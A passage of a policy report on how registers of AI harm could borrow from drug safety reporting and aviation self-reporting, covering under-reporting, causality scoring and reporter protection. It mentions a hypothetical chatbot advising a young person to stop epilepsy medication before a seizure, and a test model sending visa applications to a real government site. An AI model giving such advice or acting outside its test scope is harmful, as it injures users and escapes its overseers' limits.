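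Hospital records and consumer complaints would make a better pair than two news databases, though they are not fully independent either. A family that mentions the chatbot to a doctor is probably also more likely to file a complaint. With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate some of this dependence. But a harm that nobody connects with AI cannot appear on any list, so adding more lists will not reveal it.

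### Measured biases and argued ones

According to many papers, incident databases cover some countries, languages and victims more fully than others. These claims are plausible, but some have more support than others. The table separates the gaps measured in the studies above from those that researchers have only described or argued for.

| Suspected gap | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| News-based counts don't track self-driving collisions | AIID compared with California's mandatory reports | Measured, with imperfectly matched data |
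| Automated monitors miss failures | Microsoft's incident records | Measured at one company, mostly for technical failures |
| Victims don't complain | Surveys of fraud victims | Measured for consumer fraud, before most current AI |
| News-based databases miss AI misconduct | Posts on X compared with the AIID | Described as large, without a figure |
| English-language cases are over-represented | How the databases find their sources | Argued |
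| Wealthy or vocal victims are over-represented | How harms reach the press | Argued |
| Slow or diffuse harms are under-represented | How harms reach the press | Argued |

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), the main study of who appears in the AIID, classifies the people harmed in all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025. The public (people going about ordinary life) were harmed in 39% of incidents, users of the AI system in 35%, and vulnerable people (such as children or members of marginalised groups) in 34%. An incident could belong to several categories.

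These percentages describe the database and can't show on their own that it is biased. The 34% figure is far too low if vulnerable people suffer 60% of AI harms, but too high if they suffer 20%. The same applies to the finding that large technology companies had built or deployed the system in 35% of incidents. Journalists may cover those companies too much, or the companies may have the most users.

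Richards and colleagues say that almost all the media reports in the AIID are in English, but they don't measure how much this distorts its coverage. English-language articles can also cover harms in countries where English isn't the main language. The AIID includes the case of girls in a Spanish town whose photos were digitally altered to make them appear naked, and that of a French woman who lost $850,000 to scammers posing as Brad Pitt. Both stories became international news, but an ordinary injury in Spain or France would have been much less likely to reach the English-language press.

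To measure country bias, researchers would need to compare each country's share of entries with its share of AI use or, preferably, of AI harm. If a country has 2% of the world's chatbot users but 0.2% of the entries about chatbots, the database is missing most of that country's cases, unless people there use chatbots much more safely than people elsewhere.

The evidence on how companies treat different victims is even thinner. Richards and colleagues looked at 48 incidents that the AIID's editors had tagged as having an official response, and tentatively suggest that organisations get more substantial responses than individual users do. In one of their examples, Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay produced racist messages, but opened a formal investigation within a month after an incident in which it had harmed an organisation. Two incidents can't establish a pattern, and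 the tags are unreliable. When the researchers checked the tagged reports, 97% didn't meet the database's definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or politicians instead.

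## Drug safety reporting: a low bar for entry, with cause assessed later

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete and biased reports for more than 60 years. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after thalidomide, taken by many women for nausea in pregnancy, caused severe birth defects. *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* explains that tests done before a drug is sold reveal little about reactions that are very rare or take years to appear. Regulators therefore depend on reports made once a drug is in ordinary use. They accept these reports on very little evidence and assess the cause afterwards.

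### The four minimum criteria

Regulators and drug companies agree common rules through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The current rules on reports about drugs already on sale are in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025). A report needs four things before a company can submit it to a regulator:

- an identifiable reporter
- an identifiable patient
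- a suspect medicine
- a suspected reaction

European law sets the same minimum, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024). The revised ICH guideline took effect in the EU in March 2026, and the agency's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026) gave companies until September 18 to adapt.

"Identifiable" means only that there is reason to think the person exists. A single detail about the patient, such as age, sex or initials, is enough. The reporter can stay anonymous as long as the company knows a real person is behind the report. A social media username alone doesn't qualify. Neither does a statement that "twenty patients" had a reaction, until someone can connect the reaction to a particular patient. The company must try to obtain any of the four items that is missing.

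None of the four criteria requires proof that the drug caused the harm. The ICH guideline distinguishes an adverse event, which is anything bad that happens to a patient who has taken a drug, from an adverse reaction, which someone suspects the drug caused. If a patient or doctor volunteers a report, regulators treat the event as a suspected reaction even if the reporter doesn't mention the cause. The European Medicines Agency explained in an earlier version of its guidance that such reports "convey the suspicions of the primary sources", unless the reporter specifically said that the drug was not to blame.

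The rule is stricter when a company seeks out reports of reactions, for example through a survey or a patient support programme. A report then qualifies only if the reporter or the company judges that a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. This makes sense because a nurse who phones 1,000 patients will hear about many illnesses unrelated to the drug, while a patient who contacts the company unprompted usually already suspects the drug.

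Suspicion is enough because the people who report usually see only a small part of the evidence. Suppose 20 doctors each see one patient with liver damage after taking a new drug. None of them can rule out a virus or alcohol, so none would report if they had to be confident of the cause. Reporting on suspicion gives the regulator 20 cases to examine.

The deadline depends on how serious and unexpected the reaction is, but not on how certain the cause is. A company has 15 calendar days to report a reaction that is both serious and missing from the drug's official product information. The period starts when any of its staff or contractors has the four items. The company can't delay a volunteered report by questioning the cause. It may add its own view, clearly labelled, but must keep the reporter's description. Under the EU's code of practice for AI models, by contrast, the 15-day deadline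 for serious harm to health applies only once the company suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was involved.

A low bar lets in many doubtful reports. By January 2012, the Yellow Card scheme had received reports of depressive disorders for 872 medicines, according to *Reporting of drug induced depression and fatal and non-fatal suicidal behaviour*. It is unlikely that all of them cause depression. The researchers requested detailed data only on drugs with many reports, meaning at least 20 for non-fatal depressive disorders.

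### Judging the cause of a single case

Once a report is in, an assessor can judge how likely it is that the drug caused the reaction. One common method comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC), which manages the WHO's global database of drug reactions. It has six categories:

| Category | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, neither disease nor other drugs can explain the event, and it resolved plausibly after the patient stopped the drug. It is a specific, recognised kind of reaction, and came back on a second exposure if that test was necessary |
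| Probable | The timing fits, other explanations are unlikely, and the patient improved after stopping the drug |
| Possible | The timing fits, but disease or another drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more data and expects to get it |
| Unassessable | The information is too thin or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

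The Naranjo score, which a Canadian team published in 1981, assigns points to the answers to similar questions. An assessor answers ten questions and adds up the points, for a total between −4 and 13. A total of 9 or more counts as a definite link, 5 to 8 as probable, 1 to 4 as possible, and 0 or less as doubtful.

A hypothetical patient develops a rash two days after starting an antibiotic. The rash appeared after the drug was taken (2 points), it cleared up when the patient stopped (1), earlier studies had established that the drug can cause rashes (1), a doctor saw the rash (1), and nothing else seems likely to have caused it (2). The total is 7, which rates the link as "probable". If the patient also had a virus that can cause a rash, the score for other causes would change from 2 to −1, and the total of 4 would rate the link as only "possible".

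The report is valid in both cases. A missing answer on the Naranjo scale usually scores zero, so a report with few details gets a low score but stays in the register. An assessor who later obtains the hospital records can revise the judgement.

### Finding a pattern without sales figures

Regulators also compare reports in bulk. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which shows whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. It uses four counts, shown here with invented numbers for a drug and liver injury:

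| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 20 | b = 180 |
| All other drugs | c = 100 | d = 9,900 |

proportional reporting ratio = [a/(a+b)] ÷ [c/(c+d)]

Liver injury accounts for 20 of the drug's 200 reports, or 10%. For all other drugs it accounts for 100 of 10,000 reports, or 1%. The ratio of the two percentages is 10. If the drug had the same percentage as the others, about two of its reports would concern liver injury.

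The regulator doesn't need to know how many people took the drug. If twice as many people take it and nothing else changes, a and b both double, to 40 and 360, and liver injury is still 10% of the total. It also stays at 10% if doctors report only one reaction in 20, provided they report every kind of reaction at the same rate. A plain count of liver injury reports would change in both cases.

But a ratio of 10 doesn't mean that the drug makes liver injury ten times as likely, because the ratio doesn't account for how many patients took the drug. It would be the same whether the 20 reports came from 10,000 patients or 10 million.

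The ratio also depends on what else people report about the drug. Suppose the drug often causes nausea, which adds 1,600 reports to cell b. Liver injury would then be 20 of 1,800 reports, or 1.1%, and the ratio would drop to 1.1. The signal would disappear even though just as many people had liver injuries.

The patients' own illness can also distort the ratio. *Real world pharmacovigilance study of FDA adverse event reporting system events* examined US reports on Spiriva Respimat, an inhaler for lung disease. Respiratory problems had a ratio of 6.3, based on 2,798 reports. People who use this inhaler already have trouble breathing, so their disease may account for much of that. Digestive problems had a ratio of 0.76, which means they make up a smaller share of reports about the inhaler than of reports about other drugs, not that the inhaler protects the stomach.

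For these reasons, regulators use a high ratio only to decide what to investigate. A widely used rule of thumb requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a statistical test before anyone treats the result as a possible signal. In the EU, a signal is information that suggests a new causal link, or a new aspect of a known one, and is strong enough to justify checking. Staff first verify that the documents support it. The lead country or expert for the drug then decides whether to confirm the signal. Confirmation means that the EU's drug safety committee should discuss the signal. The European Medicines Agency specifies that it does not imply an established cause. The committee may then assess all the available evidence, including studies and laboratory data, and recommend action such as a new warning.

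### How patients gained standing

At first, most countries accepted reports only from health professionals. *Adverse drug reactions reported by consumers for nervous system medications in Europe* traces the exceptions. Swedish patients could report to KILEN, a non-profit organisation, from 1978. Dutch researchers later described their country's experience with direct reports from patients between 2004 and 2007, and a British study covered pat
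ients' reports from 2008 and 2009. Since 2012, EU law has required every member state to accept reports from patients.

A very wide range of people can now report suspected drug harms. Under the ICH guideline, patients, relatives, friends and carers can all report, and the older European guidance also listed lawyers. Reporters need first-hand information, so a report from someone who only heard about the case is incomplete until the company has tried to verify that the patient and an original source exist. A patient's report is valid without a doctor's confirmation.

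The main objection to patient reports was that the cause would be harder to judge without medical confirmation. Studies have tested whether the reports are useful anyway. *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, a 2021 review, summarises a British evaluation of the Yellow Card scheme by Avery and colleagues and Dutch work by Rolfes and colleagues. Both compared patients' reports with professionals' reports and found that patients reported more reactions and described them in more detail. Other research in the review found that patients said more about how severe their symptoms were and how the symptoms affected daily life.

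Patients also report reactions that are missing from other sources. In the same review, 11% to 35% of the reactions patients reported did not appear in professionals' voluntary reports, and 5.6% to 66% did not appear in medical records. The second range is too wide to indicate a typical figure, but even at the low end, a register built only from medical records would miss some reactions.

More detail doesn't necessarily make a report more accurate, so a better test of patients' reports is whether they help find new problems. Avery and colleagues found that adding them to professionals' reports produced more potential signals than it removed. Extra reports can remove a signal because they also change the counts for other drugs and reactions, against which each signal is measured. The added signals included 47 serious reactions that the drugs' official product information did not mention, although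 a signal is only a reason to investigate.

*Drug-induced male infertility*, a 2026 study, compared patients' and professionals' reports in the American and European databases. In both databases, 13 drugs met the criteria for a signal in patients' reports and 13 did in professionals' reports. Finasteride, a drug for hair loss and enlarged prostates, had the most reports from both groups. The lists differed further down. For example, leuprorelin, a hormone drug that doctors inject, was prominent in the professionals' American reports. The study covered only one reaction and didn't establish which signals were true, but it suggests that patients and professionals can agree on the largest problem while differing on others.

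Consumers now supply most of the reports on some products. In the Spiriva study, 85.5% of reports came from consumers and 14.2% from health professionals. The researchers thought the consumer reports might be less accurate about diagnoses, and took that into account when interpreting the data.

The right to report doesn't help people who don't know about it. Australia opened a telephone line for patients in 2003, but only 10.4% of consumers knew of any reporting scheme, according to *Reporting, Monitoring, and Handling of Adverse Drug Reactions in Australia*. Patients with side effects were more likely to tell a doctor or pharmacist than the manufacturer.

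### How much the registers miss

The best-known estimate of under-reporting comes from a 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, which covered 37 studies from 12 countries. In these studies, researchers found drug reactions without relying on reports, for example by monitoring hospitals or general practices, and then checked how many had reached the reporting system. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* gives the median rate of under-reporting across 43 estimates as 94%, with the middle half between 82% and 98%. For specific pairs of a drug and a serious reaction, the median was still 85%.

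These estimates vary too widely to correct a count by multiplying it. If 94% of reactions go unreported, each report represents about 17 reactions. At 82% it represents between five and six, and at 98% it represents 50, so the right multiplier could differ ninefold even within the middle half of the estimates. The estimates also leave out reactions that the monitoring missed.

Even serious reactions often go unreported. British estimates suggest that people report about 10% of serious reactions and 2–4% of others. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a condition in which large areas of skin peel off. It is often fatal and hard to overlook, yet the national programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases over six years. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file.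 The two studies differ in setting and method, but the gap suggests that local habits strongly affect reporting rates.

*Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, a review from April 2026, found that studies in many settings still describe under-reporting, and that a reaction may never reach the national system even when staff recognise it at the bedside. Automated searches of health records can help, but many signals still start with a clinician deciding that something is worth reporting. Drug safety systems still miss most reactions after six decades, despite legal duties on companies and trained professionals in every hospital, so registers of AI harm are unlikely to do much better.

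### What makes the count move

Publicity can raise the count very quickly. Regulators call this stimulated reporting, and it can follow a press story, a warning letter to doctors, a lawsuit or a patient group's appeal to its members. The resulting reports still count as spontaneous, so filtering by report type does not remove them from the total.

In an extreme case in New Zealand, the maker of a thyroid drug changed the tablet's inactive ingredients in 2007. The country had received 14 reports about the drug in 30 years, but after heavy media coverage it received more than 1,400 in 18 months (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, *BMJ*, 2009). Some patients may have reacted to the new tablets, but the active ingredient was the same, and the coverage probably explains most of the surge.

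The proportional reporting ratio does not correct for publicity, because publicity usually concerns one particular reaction. If news stories raised the liver reports in the earlier example from 20 to 60, and other reports stayed the same, liver injury would make up 25% of the total. The ratio would rise from 10 to 25, even though the drug would be no more dangerous than before.

Counts also change as a drug gets older. In the UK, professionals need to report only serious or unexpected reactions to established medicines, but all suspected reactions to newer ones under extra monitoring. Suppose a drug causes 100 serious and 900 minor reactions every year, and professionals report 10% of the serious ones and 3% of the minor ones. The regulator receives 37 reports a year while the drug is new, but that could fall to 10 once the drug is established and its minor reactions are well known. Reporting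 can also decline as interest in a drug fades. In the 1980s a British researcher, J.C.P. Weber, found that reports on a group of painkillers peaked about two years after launch and then declined, though later studies haven't found the same pattern for every drug.

Reporting has grown over the long term. *Pharmacogenetics and adverse drug reports* attributes part of the rise in Yellow Card reports to greater awareness, so it compares percentages within each decade instead of raw numbers. *Why are there deadly drugs?* states that US reports of serious reactions rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. Growth in use therefore explains only part of the increase, and the rest could reflect more harm, more reporting or both.

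Duplicates inflate counts further. A patient, the patient's doctor and a lawyer may each report the same reaction, and the doctor may also publish it in a journal that the drug company has to monitor. Details such as age and initials help staff match these reports, which is one reason the patient must be identifiable. If half of the 20 liver reports were duplicates and none of the other reports were, the true ratio would be 5.3 instead of 10.

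Companies can also influence what a register shows by how they describe a reaction. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented incidents of drug companies disguising the nature of the reactions they reported. The rule that companies must preserve the reporter's own words should make this harder.

### What carries over to AI

The argument for accepting reports on suspicion applies at least as well to AI. Someone harmed by a chatbot sees one conversation, can't inspect the model, and can't tell whether others received the same advice. If a reporting channel accepts the report and assesses the cause later, the case can still be compared with others. The channel can also record what the reporter observed separately from what the company believes, so that the company can register its doubts without blocking the report.

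The proportional reporting ratio could also be useful, since AI companies publish little about how people use their products. But it needs ordinary reports for comparison. A drug register gets these from thousands of complaints about headaches and nausea. The AI Incident Database excludes ordinary inconvenience and depends on published accounts, so its entries would give a distorted comparison. A company's own complaint records would be better, if staff classified the complaints consistently.

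A drug is also much more stable than a chatbot. A brand of tablet normally keeps the same active ingredient from month to month, so reports from different months can be counted together. A chatbot's maker may replace the model several times in half a year. If 20 reports about one kind of bad advice are spread evenly over ten versions, each version has two, which is below the usual minimum of three. Combining the versions would reach the minimum but could mix a fault that the company has fixed with one that it hasn't. Drug safety has a milder form of this problem with biological medicines, which can vary between batches. Under EU rules, companies should follow up to get the batch number. A model version could serve the same purpose, but chatbot users often can't see it, whereas the batch number is printed on a medicine's box.

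A drug report can include the dose and when the patient took it. Two people who use the same chatbot for an hour may receive completely different advice, so knowing the product and the length of use reveals little about what each person was exposed to. The nearest equivalent to a dose is the conversation. Several of Naranjo's questions, such as whether a higher dose made the reaction worse, have no obvious counterpart for chatbots.

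Timing is also weaker evidence for AI harms than for drug reactions. If a patient develops a rash two days after starting a rare drug, the timing alone is reason to suspect the drug. But hundreds of millions of people use a leading chatbot every week, and many of them will fall ill soon afterwards for unrelated reasons. A report of AI harm would have to rely more on what the chatbot said and whether the person acted on it.

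The last difference is that drug treatment usually involves a doctor who chose the drug, knows the patient's history and can stop the treatment to see what happens. Nobody has that role when a person asks a chatbot for advice at home, and a doctor who treats the resulting injury may never hear about the conversation. The Spiriva figures show that a register can receive most of its reports from people without medical training, although many of those may have come through drug companies, which have to pass on what patients tell them. Assessors of a drug report can ask a doctor for the patient's records, but for a chatbot they would often need the company's logs as well.

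### The test case

The mother could easily meet three of the four criteria. The ICH guideline accepts relatives as reporters if they have first-hand information, such as from seeing the seizure. Her child's age is enough to identify the patient. The seizure is the adverse event, and it could count as serious even without a hospital stay, because the guideline gives convulsions as an example of an important medical event.

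A chatbot does not meet the fourth criterion because it is not a medicine. She could name the epilepsy drug as the suspect product in a report to Portugal's medicines agency, since stopping such a drug suddenly can cause seizures, and mention the chatbot in her description. The report would probably be valid, but it would count against the drug. Anyone looking for chatbot harms would have to read the descriptions to find the case.

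A register that used the same four criteria, with "AI system" in place of "medicine", would accept her report without logs, a model version or a newspaper article. An assessor would then judge two causal links. The screenshots and the patient's own account would help show whether the advice led the patient to stop the drug. A blood test and the patient's seizure history would help show whether stopping it caused the seizure. On the screenshots alone, "possible" seems the right category. If the records showed several years without a seizure until the week the patient stopped the drug, the assessor might raise it to "probable". "Certain" would be very hard to reach, because no doctor would ask the patient to stop the drug again to see what happened.

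## Aviation self-reporting: protected reports from insiders

Pilots and air traffic controllers often know about mistakes that nobody else noticed, but they may not report them for fear of losing their licences. Since the 1970s the United States has offered limited protection to people who do report. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects accounts of near misses, hazards and broken rules, mostly from people who work in aviation.

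### Why the regulator turned to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

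The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. But it could fine pilots and suspend their licences, and it recognised that this "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", as quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. So it asked NASA, which does aviation research and has no power over pilots, to receive and analyse the reports. NASA's system opened on April 15, 1976, and the FAA still pays for it.

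### From a pilot's report to a public record

Anyone, including a passenger, may file a report, but pilots filed 66% of the 9,881 reports in April 2026 and flight attendants filed 15%, according to figures in NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026).

NASA has separate forms for pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and drone operators. Each takes about half an hour. The reporter gives facts such as the type of aircraft and the weather, then writes an account of what happened and why. NASA doesn't ask for proof or investigate whether the account is true. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the next steps:

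1. NASA stamps the report with the date and time it arrived.
2. Two analysts with experience in aviation read it within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they can alert an organisation with the power to fix it, without identifying the reporter.
3. Analysts combine reports about the same event and choose some for full analysis. They may phone a reporter to clarify the details.
4. NASA removes identifying details and returns the "ID strip", the part of the form with the reporter's name and address. The stamped strip is the reporter's proof of filing, and NASA keeps no copy.
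5. The analysts' final version goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

The de-identified records in NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026) give the month but not the day, a six-hour window for the time, and "ZZZ" for the airport. Once NASA has returned the identification strip to the reporter, it can't ask them anything else. Until 1995 NASA also removed the aircraft's make and model, according to the FAA, which must have made it hard to find a fault in one type of aircraft.

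The system excludes accidents and crimes. NASA sends reports about accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. It sends reports about crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice. In both cases the reporter's name stays on the report.

### What the protection covers

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an official circular, sets out the current rules. Reporters get two protections. First, the FAA will not use a report, or anything derived from it, to take action against someone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA can still act if it learns of the violation another way, such as from radar.

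The second protection applies in that situation. The FAA will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if all four of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of aviation rules in the five years before the event.
- The person can prove that they delivered or mailed a written report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

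The waiver covers the penalty but not the finding of a violation. Suppose radar shows that a pilot strayed into closed airspace by mistake, and the pilot files a report eight days later. The FAA may still formally find that the pilot broke the rules, but it can't suspend the pilot's licence. If the pilot makes another such mistake three years later, the earlier finding rules out a second waiver, however quickly the pilot files. Controllers covered by a separate reporting programme have their own rules.

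### How many reports NASA analyses in full

NASA's *Supporting Statement*, filed in September 2025, projects up to 126,000 ASRS reports a year. About 107,100, or 85%, would be copies that airlines forward from their own reporting programmes. People would file another 18,660 online and 240 on paper. The total therefore depends heavily on which airlines share their reports, and could change by thousands if a large airline joined or left.

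The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the industry.

The staff have not kept up with this growth. Slides by the system's director, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Hooey, 2019), show that NASA fully coded every event described in the 2,516 reports it received in fiscal year 1982, but only 29% of the events in the 34,362 it received in 1990. About 13% of reports from 2008 to 2011 reached the full public database, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Linda Connell, a former director, told InvestigateWest the share was 20% and said funding had been flat since 1997. If 13% still applies, NASA fully analyses about 16,000 reports a year. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or $24 for each report received.

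Analysts don't randomly choose which reports to process fully. In 2021 they fully processed every report about drones, hazardous materials or COVID, according to Hooey's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (2021). If drone reports made up 1% of all reports, and analysts fully processed all of those but only 13% of the others, drone reports would make up about 7% of the public database.

### Why the counts can't give rates

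NASA warns users of its data that, because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports about a problem can't show how common it is. NASA receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft leaving their assigned altitude, and says these could be more than half of all such events or a small fraction. One area may seem to have more near collisions than another only because its pilots know more about the reporting system.

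NASA says the number of reports gives a minimum for the number of events, but this holds only after analysts have merged duplicates. Two pilots on the same flight may both report, and between 1981 and 1993, 17% to 29% of each year's reports described an event that another report had already covered. The minimum also depends on reporters being right about what they saw, and some airline pilots who reported a near collision with a drone weren't sure it was a drone.

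The protection also shapes the sample, because people who fear a penalty have the most reason to file. The FAA acknowledges this motive but says it is becoming the exception as people gain confidence in the system. The motive is easy to see in NASA's January 2026 set of 50 drone records. In about 20 of them, pilots describe breaking, or possibly breaking, rules on where or how high they could fly. One pilot, a member of a search and rescue team, reread the team's permit after getting home from a demonstration and found that it did not cover the flight. NASA chose these records for their relevance, so they can't show what share of all drone reports involve possible violations.

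Suppose pilots accidentally break a rule 1,000 times a year and come across 1,000 hazards where nobody broke a rule. If they report 30% of the violations and 5% of the hazards, NASA receives 300 violation reports and 50 hazard reports, so violations would look six times as common. If the FAA then got better at detecting violations, worried pilots might report 45% of them, and the number of violation reports would rise by half even though violations hadn't increased. Deliberate violations would be rare in the data because the waiver doesn't cover them.

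In research on European pilots, *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports and also found that the number of reports depended on the type of pilot failure involved. In particular, the reports offered too few lessons about poor decisions. Accidents elsewhere can also prompt people to report, much as publicity stimulates reports about drugs. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a study of US commercial aviation in which accidents helped predict later voluntary reporting.

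A rising count can also cause political trouble. When the FAA's air traffic organisation improved its reporting, errors seemed to increase sharply, although staff were mostly recording mistakes that used to go unreported. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, the organisation responded with a new measure based on risk.

NASA's reports are much better for finding faults than for measuring them. One crew reported that an arrival chart gave an altitude of 2,000 feet instead of 3,000, and the publisher agreed to correct it. That took only one report, regardless of how many other crews had noticed the error. NASA issued 52 safety alerts in April 2026, but it says the number of accidents the system has prevented is unknowable.

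### Asking a random sample of pilots

In the early 2000s NASA also surveyed pilots through its National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS). Each month it selected pilots at random from the FAA's public list, wrote to them, and then interviewed them by telephone about how many hours they had recently flown and how often they had experienced particular events, such as bird strikes. Dividing the events by the hours gives a rate, which ASRS can't provide. Because selection was random, pilots were equally likely to be chosen whether or not they wanted a waiver of penalties.

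The survey reached 29,882 pilots between April 2001 and December 2004, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009). Of these, 25,105 answered the questionnaire for airline pilots and 4,777 answered a shorter-lived one for general aviation, which includes private flying.

In October 2007 the Associated Press reported that NASA was withholding the results of its pilot survey. Pilots in the survey had described at least twice as many bird strikes, near mid-air collisions and runway incursions as other government systems showed. NASA had argued that releasing the data could damage public confidence in the airlines. After criticism from Congress, it published an edited version.

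If the survey was accurate, the other systems were missing at least half of these events. But later reviews found serious problems with the data. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, found the project's design appropriate but concluded that sampling and other issues made the data hard to analyse. The National Academies found implausible answers for many types of event. For one type, four pilots accounted for 363 of the 541 events reported. The pilots may have given wrong answers, or someone may have entered the data incorrectly.

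Airliners also have two pilots, who may both describe the same event. A national total scaled up from their answers could be twice as high as it should be unless it allows for this. The reported gap is therefore weak evidence of how much the official systems missed. Random sampling removes the bias of relying on volunteers, but the answers still need checking.

### Airline committees and the EU's rules

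Many US airlines run Aviation Safety Action Programs, which supply most of the copies of reports that NASA receives. A committee, usually with one member each from the airline, the FAA and the employees' union, decides whether to accept a report. If it does, the employee generally faces no FAA penalty or airline discipline, but may need extra training. The committee normally rejects reports that involve crime, alcohol or drugs, false statements, or deliberate disregard for safety.

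A pilot who reports to such a programme can't be certain of protection in advance. But the committee knows who the pilot is, so it can ask more questions and recommend changes at the airline, whereas NASA can only alert others to a problem.

Counts from these programmes are also hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs one for business aviation. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows monthly reports falling from 210 in January to 146 in June. ACSF suggests that winter weather, holiday traffic, better safety or lower participation could explain the fall. In its next review, ACSF (2026) considers its data good enough to show where risk is concentrated, but not how much the risk has changed.

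EU Regulation 376/2014 provides for both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Pilots in command, controllers, maintenance staff and others in listed jobs must report certain events within 72 hours. Their employers then have another 72 hours to inform the authorities. A voluntary system covers reports from other people and reports of other events.

EU countries generally may not take action over an unintentional breach that they know about only because someone reported it, although national criminal law still applies. EU employers may not punish staff for what they report, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. The FAA's waiver, by contrast, can apply even when the FAA learned of the violation from another source, but it does not restrict employers.

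| | NASA's system | US airline programmes | EU Regulation 376/2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obliged reporters | None | None | People in listed jobs, for listed events |
| Who receives reports | NASA | A joint committee | Employers and national authorities |
| Deadline | 10 days, to qualify for the waiver | Set by each programme, often about a day | 72 hours for compulsory reports |
| Main protection | No fine or suspension | No FAA penalty or company discipline, if accepted | No official action or punishment at work |
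| Main exclusions | Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations | Crimes, deliberate disregard for safety, drugs and alcohol | Wilful misconduct and extreme disregard for risk |

Legal protection doesn't remove all fear of reporting. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites interviews in which pilots in Greece, where the EU rules apply, still worried about blame, stigma and their careers.

### Who would be the pilot at an AI company

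The closest equivalents to pilots are the engineers, safety researchers and reviewers who run AI models or read their logs. Users are more like passengers. But a pilot usually experiences a near miss directly and could die in a crash, whereas an engineer may only see a dangerous answer in a log weeks later, or never see it.

A pilot can describe most flights from memory, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* argues that a report about an attack on an AI agent may need message histories, records of the tools the agent used, and the contents of its memory. An engineer would find it hard to supply these without copying confidential company data, which may include users' private conversations.

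The reporter's identity would also be harder to hide. A report about a misleading runway sign can still be useful with the airport's name replaced by "ZZZ", but a report about a chatbot may be useless without the model's name. That name identifies the company, and only a handful of its staff may have known about the problem.

NIST, the federal standards agency, may be the best candidate for a neutral receiver in the United States because it has technical expertise and doesn't regulate AI companies. But companies' voluntary reports under the October 2026 guidance also go to the National Security Agency, and an employee might not consider that arrangement neutral. The EU's AI Office can fine companies, so its position is like the FAA's rather than NASA's. A non-profit could be independent of both government and industry, but it would need legal protection for its records or, like NASA, a policy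 of destroying them.

Copying the FAA's waiver would do little for AI engineers, because they don't need a licence to work and the penalties in the main AI laws fall mostly on companies. Engineers have more reason to fear being fired, or being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and existing whistleblower laws cover only some cases. Useful protection would have to bind the employer, as the EU's aviation rules do.

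A waiver of fines would be worth more to companies, but they may fear lawsuits from injured people more than they fear regulators. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not demand the reports as evidence. Physicians may not act as they said they would, and the same protection could deprive an injured patient of evidence.

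Other industries have had mixed results with aviation's model. NASA runs a similar system for US railways, but Wei and Heim note that only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later left. They doubt that AI companies would be more willing, because the companies compete fiercely and have almost no unions to help run a programme. The Health Care Blog's *another look incident reporting systems* (2009) argues that medicine was wrong to embrace incident reporting uncritically. It notes that aviation doesn't need a reporting system to learn about crashes, since they appear on television. Most AI harms would not become public in this way if nobody reported them to a voluntary system.

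The aviation model seems to fit mistakes during testing best. When an Anthropic model sent visa applications to a real government website, company staff had the evidence, the harm was slight and nobody appears to have intended it. An engineer who accidentally left a test connected to the internet would be in much the same position as a pilot who strayed into closed airspace. Protection might bring in such a report within days instead of months.

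### The test case

Suppose an engineer at the chatbot company, reviewing conversations about medicines, finds the one in which the chatbot advised the 19-year-old to stop taking the epilepsy drug. Unlike the mother, the engineer can see the full exchange and the model version. The engineer also finds 50 other users who received similar advice. But the log includes the seizure only if the 19-year-old later told the chatbot about it.

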